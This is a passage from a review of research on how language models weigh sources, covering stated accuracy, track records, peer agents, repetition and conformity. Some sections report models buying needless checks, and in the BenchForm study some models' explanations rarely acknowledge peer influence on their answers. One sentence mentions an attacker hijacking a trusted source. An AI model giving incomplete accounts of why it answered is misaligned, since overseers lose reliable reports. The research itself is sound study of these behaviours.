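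These rates do not show how often the models should have switched, because Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how confident the models were in their first answers. Questions in the English test usually have ten options. On such a question, an endorsement from a source with 90% accuracy multiplies the odds that an option is right by 81. Even a model that gave the right answer a 90% probability and a wrong option 2% should switch if the source endorsed the wrong option. A model that was unsure of its answer should therefore often switch.

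In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then gave them the answer of a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their first answer than to advice that agreed with it. An ideal Bayesian observer would use the stated accuracy in the same way in both cases.

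Neither experiment repeats the small-model test with large models. Guo and colleagues say that sampling hundreds of reasoned answers per question would cost too much. The larger models were also given few, if any, sources that were clearly worse than chance, so it is unclear whether such a source's endorsement of an option would make them less likely to choose it.

### How firmly a model holds what it was told

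A source's accuracy should also affect how readily a model gives up the source's claim when new evidence arrives. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the content of a belief, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations it is worth. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give heads a 50% chance. If both then see twelve heads in sixteen more tosses, the first should say 70% and the second 57%.

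In one condition, a source reports a coin's probability of heads, and the prompt describes its past reports as accurate 95% or 55% of the time. If the report is 75%, an ideal observer who treats an inaccurate report as uninformative would initially estimate the probability of heads at 74% with the better source and 64% with the other. If only four of the next sixteen tosses are heads, the probability that the better source's report is right falls to about 1%, so the observer should abandon even that report.

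Li, Wu and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the less accurate source at the start and later reduced the influence of that source's report more. When the reported probability rose by 10 percentage points, this model's first estimate rose by 9.9 points for the more accurate source and 8.2 for the other, where the ideal figures are 9.5 and 5.5. After sixteen new tosses, the more accurate source's report kept 83% of its original influence, and the other's kept 45%. Llama-3.1-8B did not discount the less accurate source and kept relying on its report after the new tosses. Gemma-3-12B discounted that source at first but also kept relying on its report.

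The wording of the question could matter more than the evidence. Qwen3-8B weighted a reported probability as if it were based on 288 observations when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, but as if it were based on only 10 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would give the report the same weight in both cases.

The researchers suggest that models keep an answer but don't track the evidence behind it, and re-estimate the weight of that evidence from the text each time. Their results for evidence without a source fit this account. Nine models with up to 397 billion parameters gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 observations when the prompt listed each toss, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the totals and added the new tosses to them, and they gave the 64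 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either format.

A source's report has no total for the models to write down, so reasoning did not lead them to a common answer. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the report and used only the new tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, while Qwen3.5-122B most often averaged the report and the tosses according to the source's stated accuracy.

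Three newer commercial models, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, gave a report only as much weight as 0.7 to 2.1 tosses, so they quickly abandoned it once they had their own observations. The published figures for these models combine both levels of source accuracy, so they do not show whether the models trusted the more accurate source more.

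## Learning who is accurate from a track record

When a prompt does not state a source's accuracy, the model has to judge the source by its past answers, which takes four steps. For example, Oren is the better of the two river forecasters in Guan's fictional village. The model first has to recall that he was right in 18 of 20 weeks, then estimate his accuracy, which comes to about 86%. When he predicts that the upper fields will flood, it has to use that estimate to judge how likely a flood is. Finally, it has to choose an action, such as moving the sheep or checking the river first, and the better choice depends on the downsides of each.

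A wrong decision about the sheep doesn't show whether the model miscounted Oren's successes, counted them correctly but ignored them, or believed his forecast and still chose badly. Four studies from 2026 measure some of these steps separately.

### Two forecasters with different records

Guan gave six models a table with one row per week. Each row had a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ford would be too deep to cross on foot, along with both men's forecasts and what the village log recorded that Sunday. The table stayed in the prompt for every later question.

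Most models counted well. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B put the stronger forecaster's score at 18 on average. GPT-5, which Guan ran with minimal reasoning, had the lowest average, at 14.25. When asked which man they would consult, all six models chose the stronger forecaster at least 96% of the time.

To test whether the models used the record, Guan showed them a new forecast from one of the men, for example that the river would reach the mill step next Sunday. The models rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings to forecasts from the man with the better record, with a gap that ranged from 15.5 points (Llama-3.3-70B) to 41.1 points (Qwen).

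Under the likelihood-ratio formula, this gap should be roughly 36 points, because the stronger man's endorsement should raise a 50% forecast to 86% and the weaker man's should leave it at 50%. Sonnet's gap of 37.8 points was close to this, and Qwen's slightly exceeded it. Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 had gaps of about 29 to 30 points. GPT-5, with a gap of 19.3 points, and Llama gave the record much less weight than they should have.

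GPT-5's small gap may come from miscounting. A forecaster who was right in 14.25 of 20 weeks would have an expected accuracy of 69%, which would justify a gap of 19 points between his endorsement and that of a man who is right half the time. The match with GPT-5's gap may be a coincidence, because the counts and ratings came from separate prompts, but it shows how a model that recalls a record wrongly can appear not to use it.

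### How far a good record reaches

Guan then had the forecasters endorse natural and spiritual explanations of other events in the village. For example, a wall of the mill might have cracked because the ground settled or because a spirit living in the mill cracked it. The prompt never included the true cause. The table shows how many more points a model gave a claim when the stronger forecaster endorsed it. In the last two columns, the models answered as residents of a village where everyone believes in spirits.

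| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, as a resident | Spiritual causes, as a resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
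| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Five models gave weight to a man's track record when judging his claims about natural causes, but hardly any when judging his claims about spiritual ones. Llama used the record almost only for further forecasts. It did not favour the man with the better record even on other facts about the same river, such as whether the ford was deeper before the village built its bridge.

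Some models may have applied the track record too broadly. The gap should normally shrink when the subject changes, but for GPT-5 and DeepSeek it did not. DeepSeek even rated claims about the real world, such as that God answers prayer, an average of 31.5 points higher when the better river forecaster endorsed them. For the other four models that Guan tested on these claims, the gap ranged from −4.4 to 10.7 points.

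The models rated claims about spiritual causes at only 0 to 7 points before anyone endorsed them. Such low ratings may leave little room for movement, but they do not by themselves prevent a gap. If a claim starts at 5% and the record applies to it in full, the stronger man's endorsement should raise it to 25%. Sonnet and GPT-5 both started at about 5%, but their gaps were only −0.1 and 3.5 points. The low starting point is a more serious objection to Qwen's result, because Qwen started at zero and no endorsement can raise a claim that a model rates as impossible.

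Guan checked this with the version in which models answered as residents. Spiritual claims then started between 26 and 63 points, well above the bottom of the scale. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the record far more weight for natural causes than for spiritual ones, and DeepSeek showed a smaller difference in the same direction. For Qwen the difference disappeared, so its earlier result probably came from the low starting point. But the check changed both the model's role and the facts of the village, so a model may have been imitating a believer instead of reasoning about a place where spirits exist. The check also used only one response to each prompt.

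### How the source explains its success

In some prompts, the stronger forecaster said he made his predictions either by reading a marked post in the water every morning or by relying on what the river spirit showed him. His record was the same in both cases. When he credited the spirit, all six models gave him about 5 to 18 points less weight on natural causes, and with GPT-5 his advantage over the weaker forecaster disappeared.

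This response is reasonable, because a man who credits a spirit for his forecasts may predict the river well and still be a poor judge of what makes cattle ill. Four-year-olds draw a similar distinction when they prefer an informant who answered correctly without help. But the spirit may not be why every model discounted the forecaster. Haiku and Qwen discounted him at least as much when he instead credited an intuitive sense of the river, perhaps because he again had no method that anyone could check.

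The spiritual explanation did not help the forecaster on spiritual causes either, except when Sonnet answered as a resident. In that case, the forecaster's advantage on these claims was 20.8 points if he credited the spirit and 2.0 points if he credited the post. Sonnet rated the claims equally plausible in both cases before anyone endorsed them, so the explanation seems to have changed what Sonnet treated the record as evidence for.

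Guan compared models with people in two further experiments. One used data from Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022), who asked people in 24 countries to judge statements that sound profound but mean nothing, such as "It is in refining that we are guided." On a seven-point scale, people rated these statements at 4.34 when a scientist made them and 3.69 when a spiritual leader did. The six models answered both as themselves and as individual participants, which made twelve comparisons. They favoured the spiritual leader in ten and treated the two speakers almost equally in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, ten of the twelve comparisons favoured the scientist, mainly because the spiritual leader lost credibility. The experiment used only two statements of each type, so it is unclear how widely this pattern holds.

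The other experiment followed Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022), who asked people to imagine that a trusted expert shared one of their beliefs but called the reason for it "a mystery". People's confidence fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. Models answering as those same people showed a similar or larger drop for scientific beliefs, but almost none for religious ones.

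Models therefore separate spiritual from scientific subjects more sharply than people do. Guan suggests that they may have absorbed how people write about religion, or that post-training teaches them not to challenge matters of faith. If either explanation is right, it is less clear that the models were judging evidence in how they treated the river forecaster.

### Records that nobody has marked

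The village log shows what the river did, but most track records don't show which answers were right. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a history of earlier questions and peer models' answers to them. In their sample history, four peers give different dates for the first day of spring in the United States, and nothing marks 21 March as correct. A model can learn from this history only if it can judge the answers itself, so such a record is most useful when the earlier questions are easier than the new one.

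The researchers began with two peers and a history of five questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, both in the history and on the new question. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on mathematics and programming questions, rewarding each correct final answer. The models reached 84% to 87% accuracy when they could also see the peers' reasoning on the new question.

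To test whether the models used the history, Zhou and colleagues left it unchanged but had the peer with the perfect record answer the new question wrongly and the other peer answer it correctly. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy was still 81% to 89% when the models could see the peers' reasoning. When they saw only the peers' answers, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in three of the four combinations of model and task, and rose by 8 in the fourth. Training had taught the models to judge the new answers directly and mostly ignore who gave them.

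This would be a good strategy if the models could judge the new answers well. But when both peers were wrong, the two models did worse than models trained to answer without peers. With the reasoning hidden, they were right at most 14% of the time. Together with the swap, these results suggest that the models chose between the peers' answers without checking either very carefully. The results alone don't show that the models were conforming, since a model that correctly trusted the better peer would also have been misled.

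### Summarising the record first

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer has been. In the second, it sees this summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Because the model doesn't see the new answers in the first stage, they cannot influence its estimate of who is reliable.

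This helped even without training. On the programming questions, with only the peers' answers visible, Qwen's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5%. The gains were smaller, at 7 to 11 percentage points, when the models could see the peers' reasoning. The researchers then trained Qwen with an extra reward for naming the reliable peer in the first stage. After this training, Qwen answered every test question correctly when it could see the peers' reasoning.

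The same reward lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points when the model was given everything at once. It had learned to guess the reliable peer's name from cues in the new answers. Separating the stages was therefore essential, at least for this model.

In a harder test, one of four peers was always right. The other three gave wrong answers, backed by reasoning in which a language model had planted small errors. The table shows the results on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, when models saw only the peers' final answers. All models had to name the most reliable peer before answering, but only the two Qwen models had been trained for the task.

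| Model | Names the reliable peer | Right answers without the history | Right answers with a summary | Right answers with a summary, after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

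A model that always followed the peer it named as reliable would answer correctly about as often as it named the right peer. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fit this pattern. GPT-5-mini identified the reliable peer slightly more often than Gemini but answered correctly only 87.8% of the time, so it must sometimes have kept its own wrong answer or followed a peer with a poor record.

GPT-5-mini's caution may have been partly justified. With a uniform prior, a peer that gets five out of five questions right has an expected accuracy of 6/7. On a question with ten options, that peer's endorsement multiplies the odds of an answer by 54. This is enough to override an answer the model holds with low confidence, but not one it holds with 99% confidence. Whether GPT-5-mini's refusals were reasonable depends on how confident it was and whether that confidence was well founded.

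The last column shows the drop when the peer with the perfect history suddenly gave wrong answers, which was 31 percentage points for Gemini and 9 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini dropped further, from 96.7% to 46.7%, when it wrote a free-form summary of the peers instead of naming one. Gemini made no mistake in trusting the peer, because nothing in the history suggested that the peer would change. But Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such trust by taking over a source with a good reputation.

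Checking the peers' past answers was much harder on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash still named the reliable peer at least 85% of the time. The trained Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time (guessing would give 25%), probably because they could not tell which of the earlier answers were right.

For the larger models, these results don't show how much of the benefit comes from splitting the task, because the comparison condition left out the history. The improvement therefore combines the benefit of having a record with the benefit of summarising it first. The test sets are also small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so a difference of a few percentage points can come from one or two answers.

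Training can also teach a model which sources to believe without a track record in its context. Research on this predates the four studies and used older models. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots from two sources. The models came to favour the more reliable source, but the researchers showed this only for recalling the descriptions, not for acting on them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used statements that gave famous people code names. One random string marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training data, and another marked statements that contradicted it. When a model with 2.8 billion parameters later trained on new statements, it absorbed more from those with the string that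 had marked reliable statements. The difference was small but greater in larger models. When a model learns reliability this way, users have no list of past answers to inspect or correct, as they would with a history in the prompt.

### From a good estimate to a good decision

The best way to deal with a partner depends on more than how reliable the partner is. Checking a reliable partner's work can be worthwhile if an error would be serious, while checking an unreliable partner's work is pointless if the result would not change the decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on, check, help or replace a partner. The prompt states every cost and the probabilities that govern the partner's performance, so the researchers could calculate the best choice for each decision.

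In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, and failures cost 4, 8 and 12 respectively. For each job, the model can delegate to the partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds, which costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 respectively. The first and third jobs are type X, and the second is an unrelated type, Y. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X. If he is, he succeeds at X jobs 90% of the time, and otherwise 30%. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of redrawing his ability at X, with a 50% chance that he is then good at it.

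Suppose the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The probability that he is good at X becomes

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

The software change lowers this to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. His chance of succeeding at the third job is 73.5%, so delegating it has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. The backup costs 3.5, so the model should delegate. If he had failed the first job, delegating the third would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the model should use the backup. His result on job Y should not matter in either case.

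The table shows how seven models did on the whole set of scenarios, and on three tests that separate particular mistakes.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Both choices right in paired histories, out of 36 | Needless checks, out of 32 | Chose to learn for later, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 34 | 5 | 9 |
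| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 29 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 31 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 29 | 14 | 3 |

Some failures reflect formatting rather than trust, because a scenario ended and counted as failed if the model's response did not contain a readable choice. This happened in at least 49 of Qwen's scenarios and 41 of DeepSeek's, judging by the number of decisions they never reached. Qwen's last place is therefore partly due to its formatting.

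In the paired histories, a model saw the same situation twice with different evidence about the partner. Sonnet was right about whether to change its choice in all 36 pairs, but both choices were optimal in only 31. In one pair, the partner had just passed or failed a quality check. The best choice was to keep the standard contract after a pass and switch to a more expensive performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed result, which was more protection than necessary, after a failure. A test that only checked whether the models reacted to the evidence would have marked both correct.

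The models were similarly overcautious in buying checks. They bought 108 that cost more than they were worth, and 61 of these could not have reduced later costs because no result would have led to a better decision.

Yet some of the same models passed up information that was worth having. In one scenario, two advisers each propose a route, and the model can either rely on one adviser or reserve both routes. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected immediate cost (1.837 versus 1.860), but the model then learns only whether at least one route worked. If it relies on one adviser, it learns whether that adviser was right, which improves its later decisions enough to lower the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet and Haiku chose to reserve both.

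In seven cases, Chu and Huang could compare scenarios of this type with versions in which the same sort of information came from an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, so it was willing to pay for information, but it never chose the informative option when the information came from ordinary work. It seems to recognise a chance to learn about a partner mainly when the option is called a check.

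The researchers also did the estimation for the models in 24 scenarios, adding the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states given everything that had happened so far. In situations the models faced both with and without these figures, Luna corrected four mistakes and made three new ones when given the figures, while Haiku corrected six and made five. Most of their choices were already right, which limits how much they could improve. Unless the models ignored the figures, the remaining mistakes cannot come from misjudging the partner's reliability.

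These scenarios are more like probability exercises than working with an unfamiliar colleague, because they give the model a list of rules it wouldn't have for a real partner. Each model also attempted each scenario only once. GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a 2026 model can choose well when given the rules, but not that it could work out a partner's reliability without them.

### Doubting a speaker without asking her

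Models show a similar gap between judgement and action in a task without stated rules. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 built structures from coloured blocks by following two speakers' instructions. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number. If a speaker asks for a stack of three green blocks and then "a yellow stack" next to it, the natural guess is that the yellow stack should also have three blocks. Such guesses were always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but were right for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions from the other, Literal Lisa. The models had to learn this difference from feedback after each structure.

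In one version, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. GPT's average rating for incomplete instructions was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's 0.1 lower. All three stayed confident when either speaker gave complete instructions, so they did not treat Lisa as unreliable about everything. Gemini continued to distrust incomplete instructions after Pia replaced Lisa, which people in an earlier experiment seldom did.

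In another version, the models could ask a question before building instead of rating their confidence. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question subtracted 5. If a guess has probability p of being right, building without asking earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking first earns 5. Asking is therefore better when p is below 75%. A model that had learned the difference between the speakers would ask Lisa about all 12 of her incomplete instructions and Pia about none of hers.

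| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT had distinguished the speakers most clearly in its ratings but asked almost no questions. Gemini asked Lisa the right number of questions but asked Pia nearly as many, and so lost about 59 of the 200 points available with her. Claude barely distinguished the speakers in either its ratings or its questions. Some early questions to Pia were sensible because the models had little evidence about her yet, but her answers kept confirming the obvious guess, and the models could have learned to stop asking.

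People adjusted more to the speaker. In the human version, participants could type questions but received no answers. The half who asked at least one question asked on 37.1% of trials with the literal speaker and 27.5% with the pragmatic one. Because asking carried no penalty and brought no benefit, these figures are not directly comparable with the models', but they do show that these participants' doubts about the speaker affected what they did.

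The models' comments at the end suggest that they also misunderstood what was wrong with Lisa. They said that she left out information more often than Pia, but both did so equally often and differed in whether a listener could safely infer what was missing.

### Which step fails

| Step | Models that mostly manage it | Models that have trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the record | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning |
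| Estimating reliability | DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3-4B and 8B when the past questions are hard |
| Using it on a new question | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B after ordinary reward training; Llama-3.3-70B on any new subject |
| Acting on it | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Small models tend to fail early, because they cannot grade the past answers or use the record only when a separate step makes them. Larger models usually identify the better source and believe it more, and their clearest failures come when they have to decide whether to rely, check or ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best example because it was tested in two of the studies. It counted the forecasters' scores correctly and gave the stronger forecaster nearly as much extra weight as he deserved, but it made three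 optimal decisions in only 58.3% of Chu and Huang's scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at the last step, but it was tested in only one of the studies, so we don't know how well it would handle the first three.

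## Majorities, repetition and copied reports

Suppose a model's context contains three documents that all give 15 October 1986 as Sarah Kim's date of birth. Three people may each have checked a different record, three websites may have copied one article, or the search software may have returned the same page three times. The text can look much the same in all three cases, but only the first gives the model three independent pieces of evidence.

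### Two users, or one user twice

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models respond to how many sources support a claim or to how often the claim appears. A fictional government agency gave one value for a detail, and social media users gave another. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the models' preferences moved from a baseline with one table on each side.

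| What the model sees on the social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, each time under a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, both times under the same user | 30.0 points |

All 13 models originally preferred the government, but they sided with social media when its table appeared twice, whether the copies came from two users or one. When two users shared a single copy, the models still preferred the government. Repeating the text therefore affected the models much more than adding a second user's name. A careful reader would instead give some weight to the second user and none to the second copy.

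Even a second independent user might not justify the reversal. With the accuracies assumed earlier, 95% for registries and 70% for social media users, the registry's version would still have a 78% probability of being correct if two independent users contradicted it.

Models also tended to prefer a table that was shown twice and marked as having no source to one that was shown once with a named source. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They rate a statement as more accurate if they have heard it before.

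An instruction to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. The researchers therefore trained Gemma-3-4B to ignore repetition. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, saw each pair of conflicting tables once. The copy in training, the student, saw the same pair with one table repeated and learned to give the teacher's probabilities anyway. The training minimised

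loss = 0.2 × D(no repetition) + 0.8 × D(repetition)

where D is the KL divergence between the student's answer and the teacher's answer to the version without repetition. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences in place.

The training examples used newspapers and private people, while the test used government agencies and social media users. With a prompt that also told the model to consider credibility, the effect of repetition in conflicts between government and an unnamed source fell from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept most of its preference for government, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. In conflicts between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

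This remedy may have a drawback. After training, the model also treated two users with separate tables more like two users who shared a table. That is an improvement if the model had been reacting to the duplicate text, but the training did not teach it when a second source should count as additional evidence. Schuster and colleagues also tested the remedy on only one small model, which had to choose an answer without reasoning. They acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in their experiment, but real documents seldom match so exactly.

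### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Web pages that share an origin often differ in wording. Naphade (2026) tested this case in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* using GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages, about nine per question. The passages come without web addresses or dates.

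For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade gave models up to ten passages that all opposed their original answer. The passages either came from different pages or were a language model's rewordings of a single passage. The table shows how often each model changed its answer and, when it did, how many passages this took on average.

| Model | Changed after distinct passages | Changed after paraphrases | Distinct passages needed | Paraphrases needed |
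|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct passages in every model, but their effect built up more slowly as passages were added. With Llama, one or two distinct passages changed more answers than the same number of paraphrases, but paraphrases changed more at higher numbers. Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as if it were consensus.

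The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of paraphrases. GroupQA has on average fewer than five passages on each side of a question, while a language model can reword one passage any number of times. If some questions ran out of distinct passages, the paraphrases had more chances to change the answer. Three quarters of the passages were also rated "weak", so an extra distinct passage often added a poor argument. But neither objection explains why a second paraphrase, which adds no new information, often changed an answer that the first had not.

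The problem was smaller when the context already held one passage on each side. Models then changed their answers less often and needed more evidence to do so. Llama also gave relatively more weight to distinct passages, though smaller models sometimes still gave more weight to paraphrases. Reasoning moved the average probability by less than half a percentage point. Llama was also poor at identifying what had influenced it. When Naphade asked which passage would change its answer most if removed, it named the right one 26% of the time.

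### Grouping records before the model answers

If models count copies as extra evidence, the software that prepares the context can remove them. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, propose grouping retrieved records by origin before adding them to the context. Within each group, the software deletes exact copies and joins the remaining passages into one record for the model. It keeps the remaining passages because later articles from the same origin may contain further details. It also records which facts belong to the same group, because four facts can form two groups in several ways and the number of groups alone doesn't distinguish them.

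This is needed because, in their tests of ungrouped text, four copies of one passage moved six open models (with up to 14 billion parameters) 9 to 52 percentage points towards the answer that the passage supported.

Their method needs a correct grouping from elsewhere, such as human annotations or shared web addresses. To measure the effect of grouping errors, they gave four small models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B) the same 160 words in the same order, either as one record or as four.

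- When the words came from a single document, wrongly splitting them into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10.3 to 32.7 points.
- When the words came from four separate sources, wrongly merging them into one record lowered it by 9.1 to 31.8 points.

Four records also contain more headers and labels than one, so Liu and colleagues ran a control in which both versions had six slots and the same total length, and only the number of slots holding the words differed. The effect kept its direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. Much of the original effect probably came from the extra headers and labels, which carry no evidence.

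The researchers then imitated a marketing campaign for fictional products. Four texts in different genres restated the same three facts from one brief. Presenting them as four records instead of one raised support for the product by 10 to 27 points in three models, but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. In a second test, the four texts had separate origins, such as laboratory tests and service records. Merging them into one record reduced their influence in three models but slightly increased it on average in Qwen3-8B. In that model, merging lowered their influence by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the reverse order.

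Grouping therefore controls how many records a model receives, but not how much weight the model gives each one. Longer records still influence the model more. When a correctly grouped record contained four passages from the same document instead of a single passage, its influence rose by 3 to 30 points. Some of that increase is reasonable, because the extra passages contain extra facts, but the method doesn't ensure that the increase is the right size.

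### When other agents agree

Models increasingly work in groups where each one receives the others' answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a test built from 3,299 difficult reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then again after six other agents have all given the same answer. In some conditions, the model is first shown five earlier rounds in which the agents were always right or always wrong, but nothing marks their answers as right or wrong.

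The table shows the share of originally right answers that became wrong.

| Model | Agents wrong, no history | Agents wrong, after always being right | Agents right, after always being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

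Weng and colleagues call all these figures conformity rates, but in the last column the models diverged from the agents. The models abandoned the right answer when the agents endorsed it, apparently because the agents had been wrong before.

The evidence justifies this less than it justifies following agents with a good history. Because the six agents always agree, they count as roughly one source. By the earlier formula for short records, their endorsement of an option on a four-option question multiplies its odds by 18 if they got all five earlier questions right, but only halves its odds if they got all five wrong. Halving the odds should reverse only a close decision, unless the model suspects that the agents are wrong on purpose. Yet the five models abandoned an average of 47.2% of their right answers when the agents had a bad history, compared with 31.3% when they had a good one.

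Disagreement among the agents had mixed effects. Llama 3 70B abandoned far fewer right answers after a bad history when only three of the six agents agreed (32.6%), but a single dissenter made Qwen2 72B abandon more. When the researchers asked the models to explain answers given under this kind of influence, Llama's explanations acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen's in 7 of 260.

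In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) varied the agents' history more finely, using a simulated quiz called KAIROS. They tested five Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An agent's "trust level" was the share of earlier rounds in which it had agreed with the model, from 0% to 100%. This is a good measure of an agent's accuracy only if the model is usually right, because an agent that shares the model's mistakes also gets a higher trust level.

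The models did respond to this history. Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers when agents who had never agreed with it proposed the most plausible wrong option, but only 54.0% when the agents had always agreed with it. When it was wrong, it also accepted the right answer more often from agents who had always agreed with it (72.5%) than from those who never had (67.1%).

Training made the models more accurate but not much better at judging the other agents. With the best reward training, average accuracy was 65.6% without other agents and 60.7% with them. Training on examples with right answers made Llama 3.2-3B accept 94.5% of corrections, up from 44.1%. But models trained this way sometimes did worse than before when the agents proposed a plausible wrong answer, so they may have mainly learned to follow the group.

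### Later results

Newer models still have these weaknesses, though how severe they are depends heavily on the question. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows how often the models replaced a right answer with the wrong one that other models gave. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions without answer options.

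| Other models' answers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one right dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

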